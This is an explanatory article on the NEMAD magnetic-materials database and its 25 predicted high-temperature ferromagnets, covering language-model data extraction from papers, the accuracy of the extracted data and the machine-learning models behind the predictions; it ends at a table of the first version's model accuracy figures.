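# The 25 high-temperature magnetic compounds predicted with the NEMAD database

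## What was announced, and what a high-temperature magnet is

In September 2025, three researchers at the University of New Hampshire named 25 compounds predicted to be ferromagnets with Curie temperatures above 500 K (227 °C), and 13 predicted to be antiferromagnets with Néel temperatures above 100 K (−173 °C). A ferromagnet is the kind of material that can stick to a refrigerator door, and it loses its magnetic order above its Curie temperature. The Néel temperature is the same limit for an antiferromagnet, a material whose atomic magnets cancel one another. The figures appear in the revised version of a preprint by Itani, Zhang and Zang (2024), *Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD)*. The team built NEMAD, a database of experimentally reported magnetic materials, by using language models to extract data from published papers. They then trained models on the database to find the candidates,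 and all 38 temperatures are those models' predictions rather than measurements.

### The announcement and its dates

The first version of the preprint, from September 2024, described a database of 26,706 entries and 62 ferromagnetic candidates. In the revised version a year later, the database had grown to 67,573 entries, the average error of the Curie temperature predictions had fallen from 62 K to 56 K, and the list of ferromagnetic candidates had shrunk to 25. The two lists come from different data and retrained models, so the 25 are not necessarily the best of the original 62.

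*Nature Communications* published the article on 24 October 2025, and the university issued a press release on 3 November. The Concord Monitor, a New Hampshire newspaper, carried most of the release on its science blog two days later. The website SciTechDaily ran a reworked text on 8 February 2026, Potier's *Breakthrough AI Tool Identifies 25 Previously Unknown Magnetic Materials* (2026), and the trade site Electronics For You had its own item on a page dated 23 February, Aafreen's *Reducing Reliance On Rare Earth Magnets*. Readers who first saw the compounds there could easily mistake February 2026 for the date of the discovery, but neither text adds any results to those in the November release.

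The release makes a stronger claim than the preprint. Potier (2025), in *UNH Researchers Harness AI to Discover Magnetic Materials*, described a database "including 25 previously unrecognized compounds that remain magnetic even at high temperatures". In the abstract of the revised preprint, Itani and colleagues call the same compounds "candidates" and their temperatures "predicted". "Remain magnetic" suggests that someone tested the compounds at high temperatures, but Potier mentions no such test. In the first version of the preprint, the team wrote above its table of examples that experiments had yet to verify the predictions, and strongly encouraged other groups to test them.

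The word "including" is also a problem. NEMAD contains materials with experimentally reported transition temperatures. The candidates came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed properties of inorganic compounds. The first version's procedure began by removing every compound already in NEMAD. If the revised screen kept that step, none of the 25 compounds are among NEMAD's 67,573 entries.

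By February, the description of the compounds had changed from "unrecognized" to "unknown", which is harder to defend because a compound in the Materials Project already has a formula and a computed magnetic state on file. If the predictions hold, nobody had recognized how hot such a compound can get and still be magnetic. Aafreen was careful to write that the models "predict" and "estimate", but still described the compounds as "identified as remaining magnetic at elevated temperatures".

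### Magnetic order and the temperature that ends it

Electrons have small magnetic moments. In most atoms these pair off and cancel, but in iron, cobalt, nickel, manganese and several other elements some are left over, so each atom acts like a tiny bar magnet. The solid's magnetism depends on how the moments of neighbouring atoms line up. The ordinary magnetic force between two atoms is far too weak to keep their moments aligned at room temperature. They are held in place by the exchange interaction, a quantum effect in which the electrical repulsion between electrons depends on whether their moments point the same way.

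In a ferromagnet, exchange favours parallel moments, which align without any applied field and together produce a magnetic pull that a person can feel. An antiferromagnet is just as ordered, but exchange favours opposite moments, which cancel and leave almost no field outside the material. Ferrimagnets, such as magnetite, the lodestone of antiquity, have opposing moments of different sizes and so keep a net magnetization. They also have Curie temperatures. In the first version, Itani and colleagues identified ferromagnets and antiferromagnets by the kind of transition temperature on record, so a ferrimagnet with a reported Curie temperature could enter the data as a ferromagnet. Some "ferromagnetic" candidates may therefore be ferrimagnets.

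Heat disrupts this order. As a ferromagnet warms, its moments wobble more and its magnetization declines, reaching zero at the Curie temperature. The Curie temperature is therefore an upper limit, and a magnet becomes weak well below it. Brännvall, Persson and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting the Curie temperature of magnetic materials with automated calculations* that some materials change from ferromagnet to antiferromagnet first and lose their order altogether only at a higher temperature. The temperature of the first change is the limit for using such a material as a magnet. The cobalt vanadate Co₃V₂O₈ makes the first change at about 6 K and the second at about 10 K.

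The measured Curie temperatures of cobalt, iron and nickel are 1388 K (1115 °C), 1043 K (770 °C) and 627 K (354 °C), according to *Ab-initio calculation of magnetic exchange interactions using the spin-spiral method in VASP* (Daglum, Stamenova and colleagues, 2025). For Nd₂Fe₁₄B, the neodymium-iron-boron compound in the strongest commercial magnets, *Calculated Curie temperatures for rare-earth permanent magnets* (Matsumoto and Akai, 2018) gives a measured value of 585 K (312 °C). *Finite-temperature micromagnetic model bridging atomic- and macro-scale magnetism* (2026), a simulation study, uses 588 K.

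So the 500 K threshold lies below all four. A candidate could exceed it and still lose its magnetism at a lower temperature than the magnets already on sale, although 500 K is above the 450 K that Matsumoto and Akai cite for car motors. High Curie temperatures are not rare among known materials, and almost 22% of the compounds in the first version of NEMAD had one above 600 K. The 25 are of interest because they might add to that stock from compounds whose Curie temperatures are not on record. In Ames Lab's *Researchers use AI to find new magnetic materials without critical elements*, Yaroslav Mudryk, a scientist at that US national laboratory, calls a high Curie temperature "an important first step", but a permanent magnet must also keep a strong magnetization and resist being demagnetized.

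The 13 antiferromagnets, which the press release left out, are "high-temperature" in a much weaker sense. A compound that orders just above 100 K loses that order well below room temperature, and antiferromagnets don't work as permanent magnets at any temperature.

### Why Curie temperatures are hard to calculate

Learning Curie temperatures from old papers is useful because the standard method for computing a solid's properties from scratch, density functional theory (DFT), describes the material at absolute zero. Tracking every electron is infeasible, so DFT instead finds the electron density with the lowest energy. For magnets, it gives the size of each atom's moment and, by comparing energies, the arrangement of moments that the material prefers. According to *Predicting the Curie temperature of ferromagnets using machine learning* (Nelson and Sanvito, 2019), large automated DFT searches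 efficiently predict basic magnetic properties and stability but are "blind" to the critical temperature.

Getting from absolute zero to a Curie temperature takes a second model. Physicists usually picture the solid as a lattice of arrows, one per magnetic atom, with a coupling energy J between each pair. Daglum and colleagues find the couplings by forcing the arrows into a spiral, using DFT to compute what the twist costs in energy, and repeating this for many different spirals. A Fourier transform then converts the energies into a value of J for each distance between atoms. The simplest route from there to a temperature is the mean-field approximation, which treats each arrow as if it felt only the average of all the others. It gives

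T = 2J₀ / 3k

where J₀ is the sum of one atom's couplings to all the rest and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

The formula also shows why the Curie temperature is hard to predict. In iron, each atom has eight nearest neighbours, and Daglum and colleagues calculate a coupling of about 21 millielectronvolts to each. Changing that figure by one millielectronvolt moves the predicted Curie temperature by about 62 K. More distant atoms have weaker couplings, but there are many of them, and in metals their contributions vary between positive and negative.

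The mean-field approximation also leaves out spin waves, the collective ripples that heat sets off among the arrows. The random-phase approximation includes them, and usually does better. Daglum and colleagues tried both on materials with well-known Curie temperatures:

| Material | Measured (K) | Mean-field (K) | Random-phase (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 1388 | 1711 | 1383 |
| Iron | 1043 | 1194 | 820 |
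| Nickel | 627 | 579 | 530 |
| Cu₂MnAl | 603 | 1008 | 713 |
| Pd₂MnSn | 189 | 275 | 242 |

The better method predicts cobalt's Curie temperature almost perfectly, but its value for iron is more than 200 K too low, and the cruder method gets closer. For a new compound, there would be no measured value to show which method was more accurate. Nickel has also been calculated less accurately than the table suggests. The review *Quantitative theory of magnetic interactions in solids* (2022) cites an earlier calculation that put its Curie temperature at 350 to 397 K, depending on the approximation.

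Earlier choices in the calculation also matter. A popular shortcut, the magnetic force theorem, doesn't let the electrons readjust to each spiral. In the software that Daglum and colleagues used, it overestimated the energy of a spiral in iron by more than a factor of two. The shortcut's reliability is still an open question in late 2026. *When the magnetic force theorem fails* (2026) compared it with full spiral calculations for iron and cobalt alloyed with platinum or palladium, and the full calculations were systematically closer to experiment. But changing the tilt of the arrows from 90 to 45 degrees still shifted the calculated temperature for iron-platinum, to around 680 K.

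Errors in calculated Curie temperatures can be large enough to ruin a search for permanent magnets. Using the mean-field approximation, Matsumoto and Akai calculated a Curie temperature for Nd₂Fe₁₄B about 1.7 times the measured value. For the related compound Nd₂Fe₁₇ they calculated 670 K, but measurements show that it stops being a ferromagnet at 326 K (53 °C). It would have wrongly passed a screen with a 500 K threshold. The same method was more accurate for the cobalt compound Sm₂Co₁₇, giving 1173 K against a measured 1200 K. In their explanation, treating atomic moments as fixed arrows suits cobalt-rich compounds, whose moments are robust, better than iron-rich ones, whose magnetism depends more on electrons that move through the metal.

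*Composition-Driven High-Entropy Alloys with Enhanced Magnetocaloric Properties* (2026), a study of two alloys, reports a similar gap of 230 to 280 K between calculation and measurement. It lists likely causes that apply widely: the calculation uses the couplings at absolute zero for all temperatures, treats the moments as rigid, ignores couplings beyond a certain distance, and assumes a crystal without the defects and strains of a real sample. The calculated difference between the two alloys, however, matched experiment. DFT is often good at ranking similar compounds, but that is of limited help when the compounds in a search have little in common.

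A conventional calculation also requires a specialist to decide which magnetic state to start from and how many shells of neighbours to include, so most studies treat one material or a handful. Brännvall and colleagues tried to automate this work. Their method calculates the energy difference between the ordered state and a state whose magnetic moments point at random, then converts it into a temperature using constants fitted to measured values. Over 32 magnets, the predicted temperatures differed from the measured ones by an average of 126 K (the mean absolute error). For two materials, including gadolinium, DFT gave an antiferromagnetic ground state, although experiments show that they are ferromagnets. A typical compound took several hundred processor-core hours.

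Nelson and Sanvito had already reached an error of about 50 K by training a model on the measured Curie temperatures of about 2,500 magnets, using only chemical composition as input. Comparing this error with that of Brännvall and colleagues somewhat overstates the advantage of machine learning, because the two groups tested different materials. Their R² values, which measure the share of the variation in measured values that a model accounts for, are much closer, at 0.81 for Nelson and Sanvito and 0.77 for Brännvall and colleagues. But a trained machine-learning model needs very little computation to make a prediction.

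Itani and colleagues give much the same reasons for not relying on DFT. They consider it unreliable for many magnets, especially those with mobile electrons, and note that it requires a known crystal structure and takes much more computation when the crystal's repeating unit is large. A model trained on measurements avoids the chain of approximations because the measured temperature already reflects the effects of heat, defects and long-range couplings in a real sample. But it needs a large number of measurements. MAGDATA, a hand-compiled database, covered only around 2,000 materials, and most of the remaining evidence was scattered through journal articles.

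## How language models built the database from published papers

Researchers have measured thousands of Curie and Néel temperatures, but they report them in different ways. The temperature may appear in the abstract or only in a table. An article on a family of compounds such as La₁₋ₓSrₓMnO₃, in which strontium replaces a fraction x of the lanthanum, may give a temperature for each value of x. A prediction model needs these data in rows that each pair one composition with one temperature. Collecting them by hand "would take an enormous amount of effort", Itani said in the press release by Potier. The New Hampshire team instead used language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

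### Collecting the articles

For the first version of NEMAD, the team searched journal websites for the words "ferromagnetic", "anti-ferromagnetic", "Curie" and "Néel", and collected the digital identifiers of about 40,000 articles (more than 50,000 according to a poster by Itani and colleagues on the same version). The team downloaded the articles, mainly from the publisher Elsevier, as XML, a format in which tags mark each heading, paragraph and table. A script then converted the text and tables into plain text and saved each article's title, abstract and body with its identifier.

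About a third of the entries in the database were antiferromagnets, and nearly all the rest were ferromagnets. The team gave two reasons for the imbalance. First, metallurgists can make an unlimited number of alloys, and those that contain iron are usually ferromagnetic. Second, many antiferromagnets are transition-metal oxides, and their discoverers often used publishers other than Elsevier, such as the American Physical Society. The team did not download those articles, so the database lacks their data.

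### From selected fragments to whole articles

NEMAD grew from a workflow that Zhang, Itani and colleagues described in *GPTArticleExtractor* (2024). They tried it on 22,120 articles published in the *Journal of Magnetism and Magnetic Materials* between 2000 and 2023.

GPT-3.5, a cheap OpenAI model, first checked each article's title and abstract to determine whether it was a research study about materials. Software split the articles that passed into chunks of 500 tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converted each chunk and each of the team's questions into a list of numbers, with similar lists for text on similar subjects, and selected the five chunks that most closely matched each question. GPT-3.5 used these chunks to answer separate questions about the compounds, transition temperatures, crystal structure and space group, which is a label for the crystal's symmetry. GPT-4,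 which cost 30 times as much per token, did only the last step, combining the answers with the title and abstract into one structured record.

Splitting the work up in this way saved money, and it also got around the limits on how much text the models could handle. It identified 4,639 articles as reporting magnetic materials, and Zhang and colleagues compared the output for each with the original:

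| What the hand check found | Share of the 4,639 |
|---|---|
| Structure and transition temperature | 44.5% |
| Temperature only | 20.4% |
| Structure only | 15.5% |
| Theory papers, with calculated temperatures | 2.8% |
| Irrelevant | 16.8% |

The finished database contains only the 2,035 complete entries. The team's 83.2% accuracy figure was calculated by counting everything outside the "irrelevant" row as accurate, including the theory papers and the incomplete entries, so it is a looser measure than the share of records that are correct.

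They also checked 100 articles that the workflow had left out and found that 13 belonged in the database. At that rate, it had missed about 2,000 eligible articles, roughly as many as it had found. Some of the missed sentences were long and complicated, and the 500-token limit could split them. Other articles gave their temperatures only in tables or images, which the workflow couldn't process.

The team ran into two more problems when they scaled the method up for NEMAD. If an article covered several materials, the selected chunks sometimes left some of them out. The workflow also worked poorly for formulas that contain a variable. An article on La₁₋ₓSrₓMnO₃ might give the formula in its title, the values of x in its methods section and the temperatures in a table, so no single chunk would contain all three.

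The team then stopped selecting chunks and gave OpenAI's newer GPT-4o the whole article except the introduction and reference list. Their prompt asked for exact compositions, including every value of a variable that the article mentioned, and contained one example of the output they wanted. GPT-4o returned a list with a separate entry for each composition, and the team judged the results more complete and more precise than before. Leaving out the introduction probably helped too, because authors often quote other groups' measurements there. The method reads only text, so it still misses temperatures that appear only as a kink in a plotted curve.

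A model that reads a whole article at once can also mix up the materials in it. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) tested a different language-model pipeline and found that 62.5% of the pipeline's errors were confusions, mostly cases where the model assigned one material's property to another. Sometimes the model filled in a missing value for a poorly described sample with a number from a well-described one. In magnetism, such mistakes would be most likely in an article on a dozen compounds whose formulas differ only in the value of x.

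### What an entry contains

The prompts for the first version asked for 13 properties of each material:

- **Composition:** the chemical formula.
- **Transition temperatures:** the Curie, Néel and Curie–Weiss temperatures. The last is an extrapolation from how the material responds to a magnetic field when it is too hot to be ordered, and in antiferromagnets it is usually negative.
- **Structure:** the crystal structure, lattice structure, lattice parameters (the dimensions of the repeating unit) and space group.
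- **Magnetic properties:** the magnetization, the magnetic moment, the susceptibility (how strongly the material responds to a weak field), the remanence (the magnetization left when the field is gone) and the coercivity (the reverse field that removes it).

The team kept an entry only if it had at least a composition and a transition temperature. Other details were often missing. Of the 11,923 different ferromagnetic compositions they prepared for their prediction models, only 5,176 had both a crystal system and a space group.

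*Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* (Mahata and Priefer, 2026) describes a looser rule, under which NEMAD kept an entry if it had a composition and at least one magnetic property or transition temperature. If the team relaxed the rule for the revised version, some of the added entries have no Curie or Néel temperature and can't help train a model to predict one. The sources may also have changed. Mahata and Priefer mention "historical sources" alongside scientific articles, and in the release by Potier, Zang suggests using the project's language model to turn images of library holdings into modern text. The revised database probably includes scanned older works that the XML downloads didn't cover.

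The database also has far fewer records of the magnetic properties that matter most for permanent magnets than its size suggests. For their study of soft magnets, which need a low coercivity, Mahata and Priefer found 1,736 relevant records with both a Curie temperature and a coercivity.

Even where NEMAD includes structural information, it is coarse, because a space group gives a crystal's symmetry but not the positions of its atoms. Schoener, Hu and colleagues (2026) needed those positions for *A New Workflow for Materials Discovery*, so they matched NEMAD entries to the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a collection of measured structures. Matching by formula alone gave them 8,213 entries with Curie temperatures, and requiring the space group to agree as well reduced that to 3,821. The excluded entries don't necessarily have wrong space groups, since many have none and a single formula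 can crystallize in several ways. Where one structure matched several NEMAD rows with different space groups or magnetic properties, the researchers picked a row at random.

NEMAD describes the magnetism just as briefly. *MagTrace* (2026) points out that NEMAD records at most the kind of magnetic order, such as ferromagnetic or antiferromagnetic. MAGNDATA, a far smaller database compiled by hand, describes the full arrangement of the magnetic moments in each material.

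### Precision and missing data

To test the extraction, the team checked 200 randomly chosen records and reported a precision of 0.97, meaning that 97% of them were correct and about six were wrong. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 6.5%. At 3%, about 800 entries in the first version of the database would be wrong.

That is a good result. The review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) reports that some of the best language-model pipelines typically reach precision and recall between the high 80s and the mid-90s in percent. Recall is the share of the relevant data in the articles that the program finds. The review also warns against comparing such figures closely, because each group builds its own test set.

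A program can have high precision but low recall. Suppose that a set of articles contains 1,000 transition temperatures and a program extracts 100 of them, 97 correctly. Its precision is 97%, but its recall is only 9.7% because it missed most of the data. Improving one figure can also worsen the other. In *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*, a single pass over each article had a precision of 0.978 and a recall of 0.896. Adding further stages raised the recall to 0.991 but lowered the precision to 0.941.

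Recall is also more tedious to measure, because someone has to read whole articles and list everything the program should have found. Checking a record's precision only requires looking up one number in one article. The New Hampshire group's nearest equivalent to a recall measurement was a check of 100 rejected articles by Zhang and colleagues, which implies that the old workflow missed about half of the eligible articles in its journal. GPT-4o and the table converter should have improved on that, but the figure of 0.97 doesn't measure the improvement.

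Gaps in NEMAD could have made a known compound look like a discovery among the 25 candidates. The first version's search skipped compounds already in the database, but if the extraction had missed a Curie temperature measured years ago, that compound would have stayed in the search. Old measurements are the most likely to be missing. When Zhang and colleagues checked the old workflow's output by hand, they had to throw out many articles from before about 2012, which suggests that the models worked better on recent writing.

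### The Cambridge databases

A group at the University of Cambridge built a similar database before large language models were good enough for the job. Court and Cole (2018), in *Auto-generated materials database of Curie and Néel temperatures via semi-supervised relationship extraction*, used ChemDataExtractor, a program that recognizes chemical names and looks for fixed word patterns, such as a compound followed by "Curie temperature", a number and a unit. They extracted 39,822 records from 68,078 articles. Precision was 73% in a check of 200 records, and recall was 56% on a separate set of 50 articles. They favoured precision over recall because they considered correct records more important than full coverage.

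Many of the language models' errors came from notation. Physicists write T_c for both the Curie temperature and the temperature at which a superconductor loses its resistance. The models couldn't distinguish the two, so they entered many superconducting temperatures in the database as Curie temperatures.

In December 2025, *A dataset of Curie and Néel temperatures* (Kelly and Cole, 2025) presented a successor with 56,037 records from 108,181 articles. Kelly and Cole used a newer version of the program, with a component that learns sentence patterns from examples. Its precision was 72% and its recall 61%, measured on 230 articles. Some papers call the Curie–Weiss temperature the "paramagnetic Curie temperature", and the program recorded it as an ordinary Curie temperature. Kelly and Cole deleted every record with a negative temperature in kelvins, which is impossible for a real Curie temperature,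 but that filter can't catch positive Curie–Weiss temperatures. NEMAD has a separate field where GPT-4o could record Curie–Weiss temperatures.

| Database | Records | Distinct compounds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court and Cole | 39,822 | 17,097 | 73% | 56% |
| Kelly and Cole | 56,037 | 18,819 | 72% | 61% |
| NEMAD, first version | 26,706 | about 16,800 | 97% | — |

The groups checked their records differently, but that alone can't explain a gap of 24 or 25 percentage points in precision. The Cambridge software works mainly sentence by sentence, and it often fails when a compound and its temperature are in different paragraphs. A language model given the whole article can connect them. The Cambridge databases also have advantages. Their makers measured recall, and every record in the 2025 dataset includes its source sentence, so users can check a number in seconds.

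### Entries, compounds and cleaning

The table also shows that the databases contain far fewer distinct compounds than records, because popular materials appear repeatedly. Bismuth ferrite, BiFeO₃, accounts for 920 records in the 2018 Cambridge database. Kelly and Cole searched 40,000 more articles than their predecessors and gained 16,000 records, but only about 1,700 more distinct compounds. Only 3,740 compounds appear in both databases. Each search must have missed many compounds that the other found, although different spellings of the same formula probably account for some of the mismatch.

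The first version of NEMAD had about 16,800 distinct magnetic compounds. This estimate comes from a later step, in which the team combined the database with 11,389 non-magnetic materials and had 28,168 unique entries in total. The revised version's 67,573 is also a count of entries, and the number of distinct compounds is certainly lower. Databases that aren't built automatically repeat materials too. According to *MagTrace*, 464 of the 1,558 MAGNDATA materials with a plain chemical formula have two or more entries.

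Anyone training a model on NEMAD has to decide how to handle repeated records and other problems in the data. In *Indirect prediction and screening of frustrated magnetic materials using machine learning*, Burganova, Piyanzina and colleagues (2026) searched for materials in which competing interactions hinder magnetic order. They describe NEMAD as having more than 33,000 records, a total between those of the first and revised versions, and say that it needed "extensive curation". They removed remarks about synthesis conditions, particle size, isotopes or the form of the sample from many of the material names, and standardized the formulas. They then averaged duplicate measurements, and deleted inconsistent records and compositions whose reported temperatures conflicted.

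Burganova and colleagues finished with 3,942 compounds for the Néel temperature and 2,378 for the Curie–Weiss temperature. Most NEMAD entries are for ferromagnets, which have no Néel temperature, so most of the reduction doesn't reflect errors. But the New Hampshire team had found 5,389 usable antiferromagnets in the smaller first version, so Burganova and colleagues must have been considerably stricter. Different filtering rules can also produce a higher count. Ajaib, Nasir and Rehman (2025), in *Explainable AI for Curie Temperature Prediction in Magnetic Materials*, also started from the first version and removed duplicates, ambiguous entries and non-numeric temperatures. Their four groups of remaining materials total about 13,060, compared with the New Hampshire team's 11,923 ferromagnets.

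Averaging can discard real information along with the errors. A nanoparticle and a large crystal of the same compound may have different Curie temperatures, but without a note of particle size they look like repeat measurements of the same material. Mahata and Priefer found 164 compositions with more than one record in their selection, with a median gap of 42 K between a composition's highest and lowest Curie temperatures. They list differences in processing, sample form and measurement conditions as possible causes, along with extraction mistakes. Their data no longer identified the source of each record, so they couldn't tell which cause applied. A model given only the formula can't predict such differences, which probably account for part of the 56 K average error in the revised version's Curie temperatures.

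The slower alternative is to check the data by hand. *Predicting the Curie Temperature of Magnetic Materials with Machine Learning* (2025) compared the 2018 Cambridge data with a set that its authors assembled from several databases and reviewed manually. Models trained on the reviewed set made better predictions, though it had only 2,504 samples, about a sixteenth as many as the Cambridge data.

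## How the models predict magnetism from a chemical formula

Language models helped build the NEMAD database, but the predictions come from much smaller programs that the New Hampshire team trained on it. These programs take in numbers instead of text. One sorts compounds into ferromagnets, antiferromagnets and non-magnetic materials, and others estimate a Curie or Néel temperature. The first version of the preprint explains how the team built them. Its main models used only information from the chemical formula.

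Training such a program means adjusting it until its outputs come close to the measured values. A program with enough adjustable parts can overfit, which means that it matches its training examples almost perfectly, errors included, but does badly on new compounds. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe the usual way to detect overfitting, which is to keep back some of the data as a test set and see whether the errors there are much larger than on the training examples. They add that researchers should use a separate validation set, not the test set, to make decisions about the model.

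Itani and colleagues used 60% of the compounds to train the models that use decision trees, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They used 80% to train the neural networks and 20% to test them, and described no validation set, so the networks had a third more training examples. If the team used test results to choose the networks' design, the networks' scores are slightly too high.

### Turning a formula into numbers

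The team found 84 different elements in the data and gave each one a place in a list. For any compound, the number in place i is

pᵢ = nᵢ / N

where nᵢ is the number of atoms of element i in the formula and N is the total number of atoms. MnCo₂Si, one of the 62 ferromagnetic candidates in the first version, has one manganese atom, two cobalt atoms and one silicon atom, so N is 4. The proportions are 0.5 for cobalt and 0.25 each for manganese and silicon, and the other 81 places contain zeros. Mn₂Co₄Si₂ would produce exactly the same list.

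From these proportions the team calculated further inputs, or features. To get the average atomic number, they multiplied each element's atomic number by its proportion and added up the results:

0.25 × 25 + 0.5 × 27 + 0.25 × 14 = 23.25

They averaged the atomic weight, the electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons in a bond), the magnetic moment, and the column and row in the periodic table in the same way.

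Two more features describe how evenly the atoms are spread over the elements. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared proportions. The entropy multiplies each proportion by its natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. For MnCo₂Si they are

L2 norm = √(0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.61

entropy = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.25 ln 0.25) ≈ 1.04

A pure element has a norm of 1 and an entropy of 0. The norm falls and the entropy rises as a compound contains more elements in more equal proportions. Neither value depends on which elements are present. LiFeRh₂, another candidate from the first version, has the same norm and entropy as MnCo₂Si because its atoms are also in the ratio 2:1:1.

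The last two features are the combined share of iron, cobalt and nickel and the combined share of rare earths. Iron, cobalt and nickel are the elements most associated with high Curie temperatures. The first share excludes manganese, although its atoms often have large magnetic moments. For MnCo₂Si, the two shares are 0.5 and 0. These two features bring the total named in the first version to 94 numbers per compound.

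The extra features can be calculated from the 84 proportions and a periodic table, so they add no new information about the compound. They are still useful because a decision tree tests one number at a time. Suppose that compounds with more than 40% iron, cobalt and nickel in total tend to have high Curie temperatures. A tree can pick them out with a single test on the combined share, but it would need a long series of tests on the three separate proportions to approximate the same rule.

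The benefit is probably modest. Mahata and Priefer compared sets of features on their much smaller selection from NEMAD, using ten different splits of the data. Their Curie temperature models had an average R² of 0.600 with little more than the element proportions, and 0.630 with a large set of elemental statistics added. The larger set did better in seven of the ten splits. Their statistics also included the highest value, lowest value and spread of each elemental property, which can't be determined from an average alone. For example, many very different mixtures of elements have an average atomic number near 23.25.

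### Forests, boosted trees and neural networks

The team trained three kinds of model to predict temperatures from these numbers.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. The first might be whether iron, cobalt and nickel make up more than 40% of the atoms, and the next test depends on the answer. Each path through the tree ends at a small group of training compounds, and their average Curie temperature is the prediction. In the first version, the trees could keep dividing the data until a group contained a single compound, so a tree used alone would overfit badly.

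A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. The team used 1,000. Each tree was built from a different random sample of the training compounds, and each test in it was chosen from a random handful of features. The trees therefore make different errors, and much of the error cancels in the average. Because every prediction is an average of measured temperatures, a forest can't predict a Curie temperature above the highest one in its training data.

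XGBoost, short for "extreme gradient boosting", also uses trees, but it builds them one after another. Each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier trees, and the program adds a fraction of that correction, which the team set at 8%, to its running prediction. If the running prediction for a compound is 400 K too low and every new tree estimates the remaining error exactly, the first tree reduces the error by 32 K, to 368 K, and after 30 trees about 33 K is left. The team used 500 trees. Taking small steps limits the damage from any one badly fitted tree, and the team also restricted each tree to a random 80% of the compounds and 60% of the features.

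This method is not specific to magnets. Chen and Guestrin presented it in *XGBoost* (2016), where they report that all the top ten teams in a 2015 data-mining competition had used it. *Machine learning approach for mapping the stable orbits around planets* (2024) also uses it, among other methods.

A neural network passes the numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The team's networks had eight layers between input and output. The weights start at random values, so two networks with the same design and data make somewhat different predictions. The team trained 30 networks and averaged their outputs, which worked better than using one.

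The three kinds of model can disagree widely. For MnCo₂Si, the forest predicted a Curie temperature of 662 K, the networks 823 K and XGBoost 991 K. But for FeCo₂Ge, another candidate from the first version, all three predictions fell between 999 and 1068 K. The forest gave the lowest figure for 19 of the 22 ferromagnets in the first version's table of examples. Averaging over many trees may make its predictions more conservative, but the choice of examples also contributes. The team picked compounds for which XGBoost and the networks both predicted more than 500 K, which favours compounds whose Curie temperatures those two models happened to overestimate.

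### Telling magnets from non-magnets

A model trained only to predict Curie temperatures will return one for any formula, even that of a nonmagnetic compound such as table salt. The team therefore needed a separate classifier to decide whether a compound was magnetic and, if so, what kind of magnetism it had. The classifier is a random forest of 500 trees. Each tree outputs a class, and the most common class becomes the prediction.

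NEMAD contains only magnetic materials, so a classifier trained on it alone would have labeled every compound, even table salt, as either a ferromagnet or an antiferromagnet. The team therefore added 11,389 stable non-magnetic materials from the Materials Project to their own data.

The magnetic examples have experimental labels, but the non-magnetic ones have calculated labels. According to *Magnetic Properties*, a page of the Materials Project documentation, the calculations start from a ferromagnetic arrangement by default. A compound gets the label "non-magnetic" if its atoms' magnetic moments end at or near zero. This loss of the initial moments is reasonable, though not experimental, evidence that the compound isn't a ferromagnet.

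Combining two databases could also let a classifier score well by recognizing which database a compound came from, without capturing much about magnetism. NEMAD has many entries with fractional formulas, such as La₀.₇Sr₀.₃MnO₃, whereas the Materials Project describes ideal crystals with whole-number formulas, so features such as the entropy could help tell the two apart. This problem wouldn't show up on the test set, which has the same mixture of sources. In the search for new magnets, however, every compound came from the Materials Project, so recognizing the database wouldn't help and could even lead the classifier to label magnetic compounds as non-magnetic.

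In the revised version, the classifier put 90% of materials in the right class. That figure covers all three classes, so the accuracy for antiferromagnets alone could be lower. In the first version, the classifier did worse on antiferromagnets than on the other two classes. They were also the smallest class, with only about a fifth of the examples. A classifier that was right about 95% of the ferromagnets and non-magnetic materials but only 70% of the antiferromagnets would still have an overall accuracy of 90%.

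The weakness also has a physical cause. Whether neighbouring moments align or oppose each other depends on the distances and angles between atoms, which a formula doesn't give. A small change in composition can also change the magnetic order. LaMnO₃ is an antiferromagnet, but replacing about a third of its lanthanum with strontium makes it a ferromagnet. That replacement shifts only about 0.06 from lanthanum to strontium in the list of proportions.

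### Why the team discarded cold ferromagnets

Of the 11,923 ferromagnets, about 51% had Curie temperatures below 300 K and only 22% above 600 K. The team considered this a poor basis for predicting high Curie temperatures, so they made a second, "balanced" dataset of 8,249 compounds by randomly removing some of the compounds below 300 K. By these figures, the share below 300 K fell to about 29% and the share above 600 K rose to about 32%.

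Models trained on the full set tended to underestimate high Curie temperatures. Duarte and colleagues explain this mathematically. When training minimizes squared error, the best prediction for an input is the average of the outcomes for that input. Compounds with similar formulas can have very different Curie temperatures, and where low temperatures are more common, they lower the average.

Suppose ten training compounds have nearly identical features, but seven have a Curie temperature of 250 K and three have one of 750 K. The model predicts their average, 400 K, for all ten, which is 350 K too low for the high-temperature compounds. If the team randomly discards four of the low-temperature compounds, the average rises to 500 K and the error for the high-temperature ones shrinks to 250 K. But the error for the low-temperature ones grows from 150 K to 250 K.

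In a search for compounds above 500 K, balancing the training data therefore makes the models less likely to miss a high-temperature ferromagnet but more likely to wrongly select a low-temperature one. That may be sensible if the aim is to find compounds worth testing, but the predictions then reflect a mix of temperatures that the team chose, which may differ from the mix among the compounds being searched.

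### The team's own accuracy figures

The first version gave results for each type of model on both datasets. Besides R² and the mean absolute error (MAE), it reported the root mean square error (RMSE), which squares the errors before averaging them and so gives large ones more weight.

| Model, first version | Dataset | R² | MAE (K) | RMSE (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Full | 0.80 | 70 | 114 |
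| Random forest | Balanced | 0.83 | 72 | 113 |
| 30 neural networks | Full | 0.79 | 63 | 118 |
| 30 neural networks | Balanced | 0.84 | 64 | 110 |
| XGBoost | Full | 0.80 | 66 | 114 |
| XGBoost | Balanced | 0.86 | 62 | 105 |

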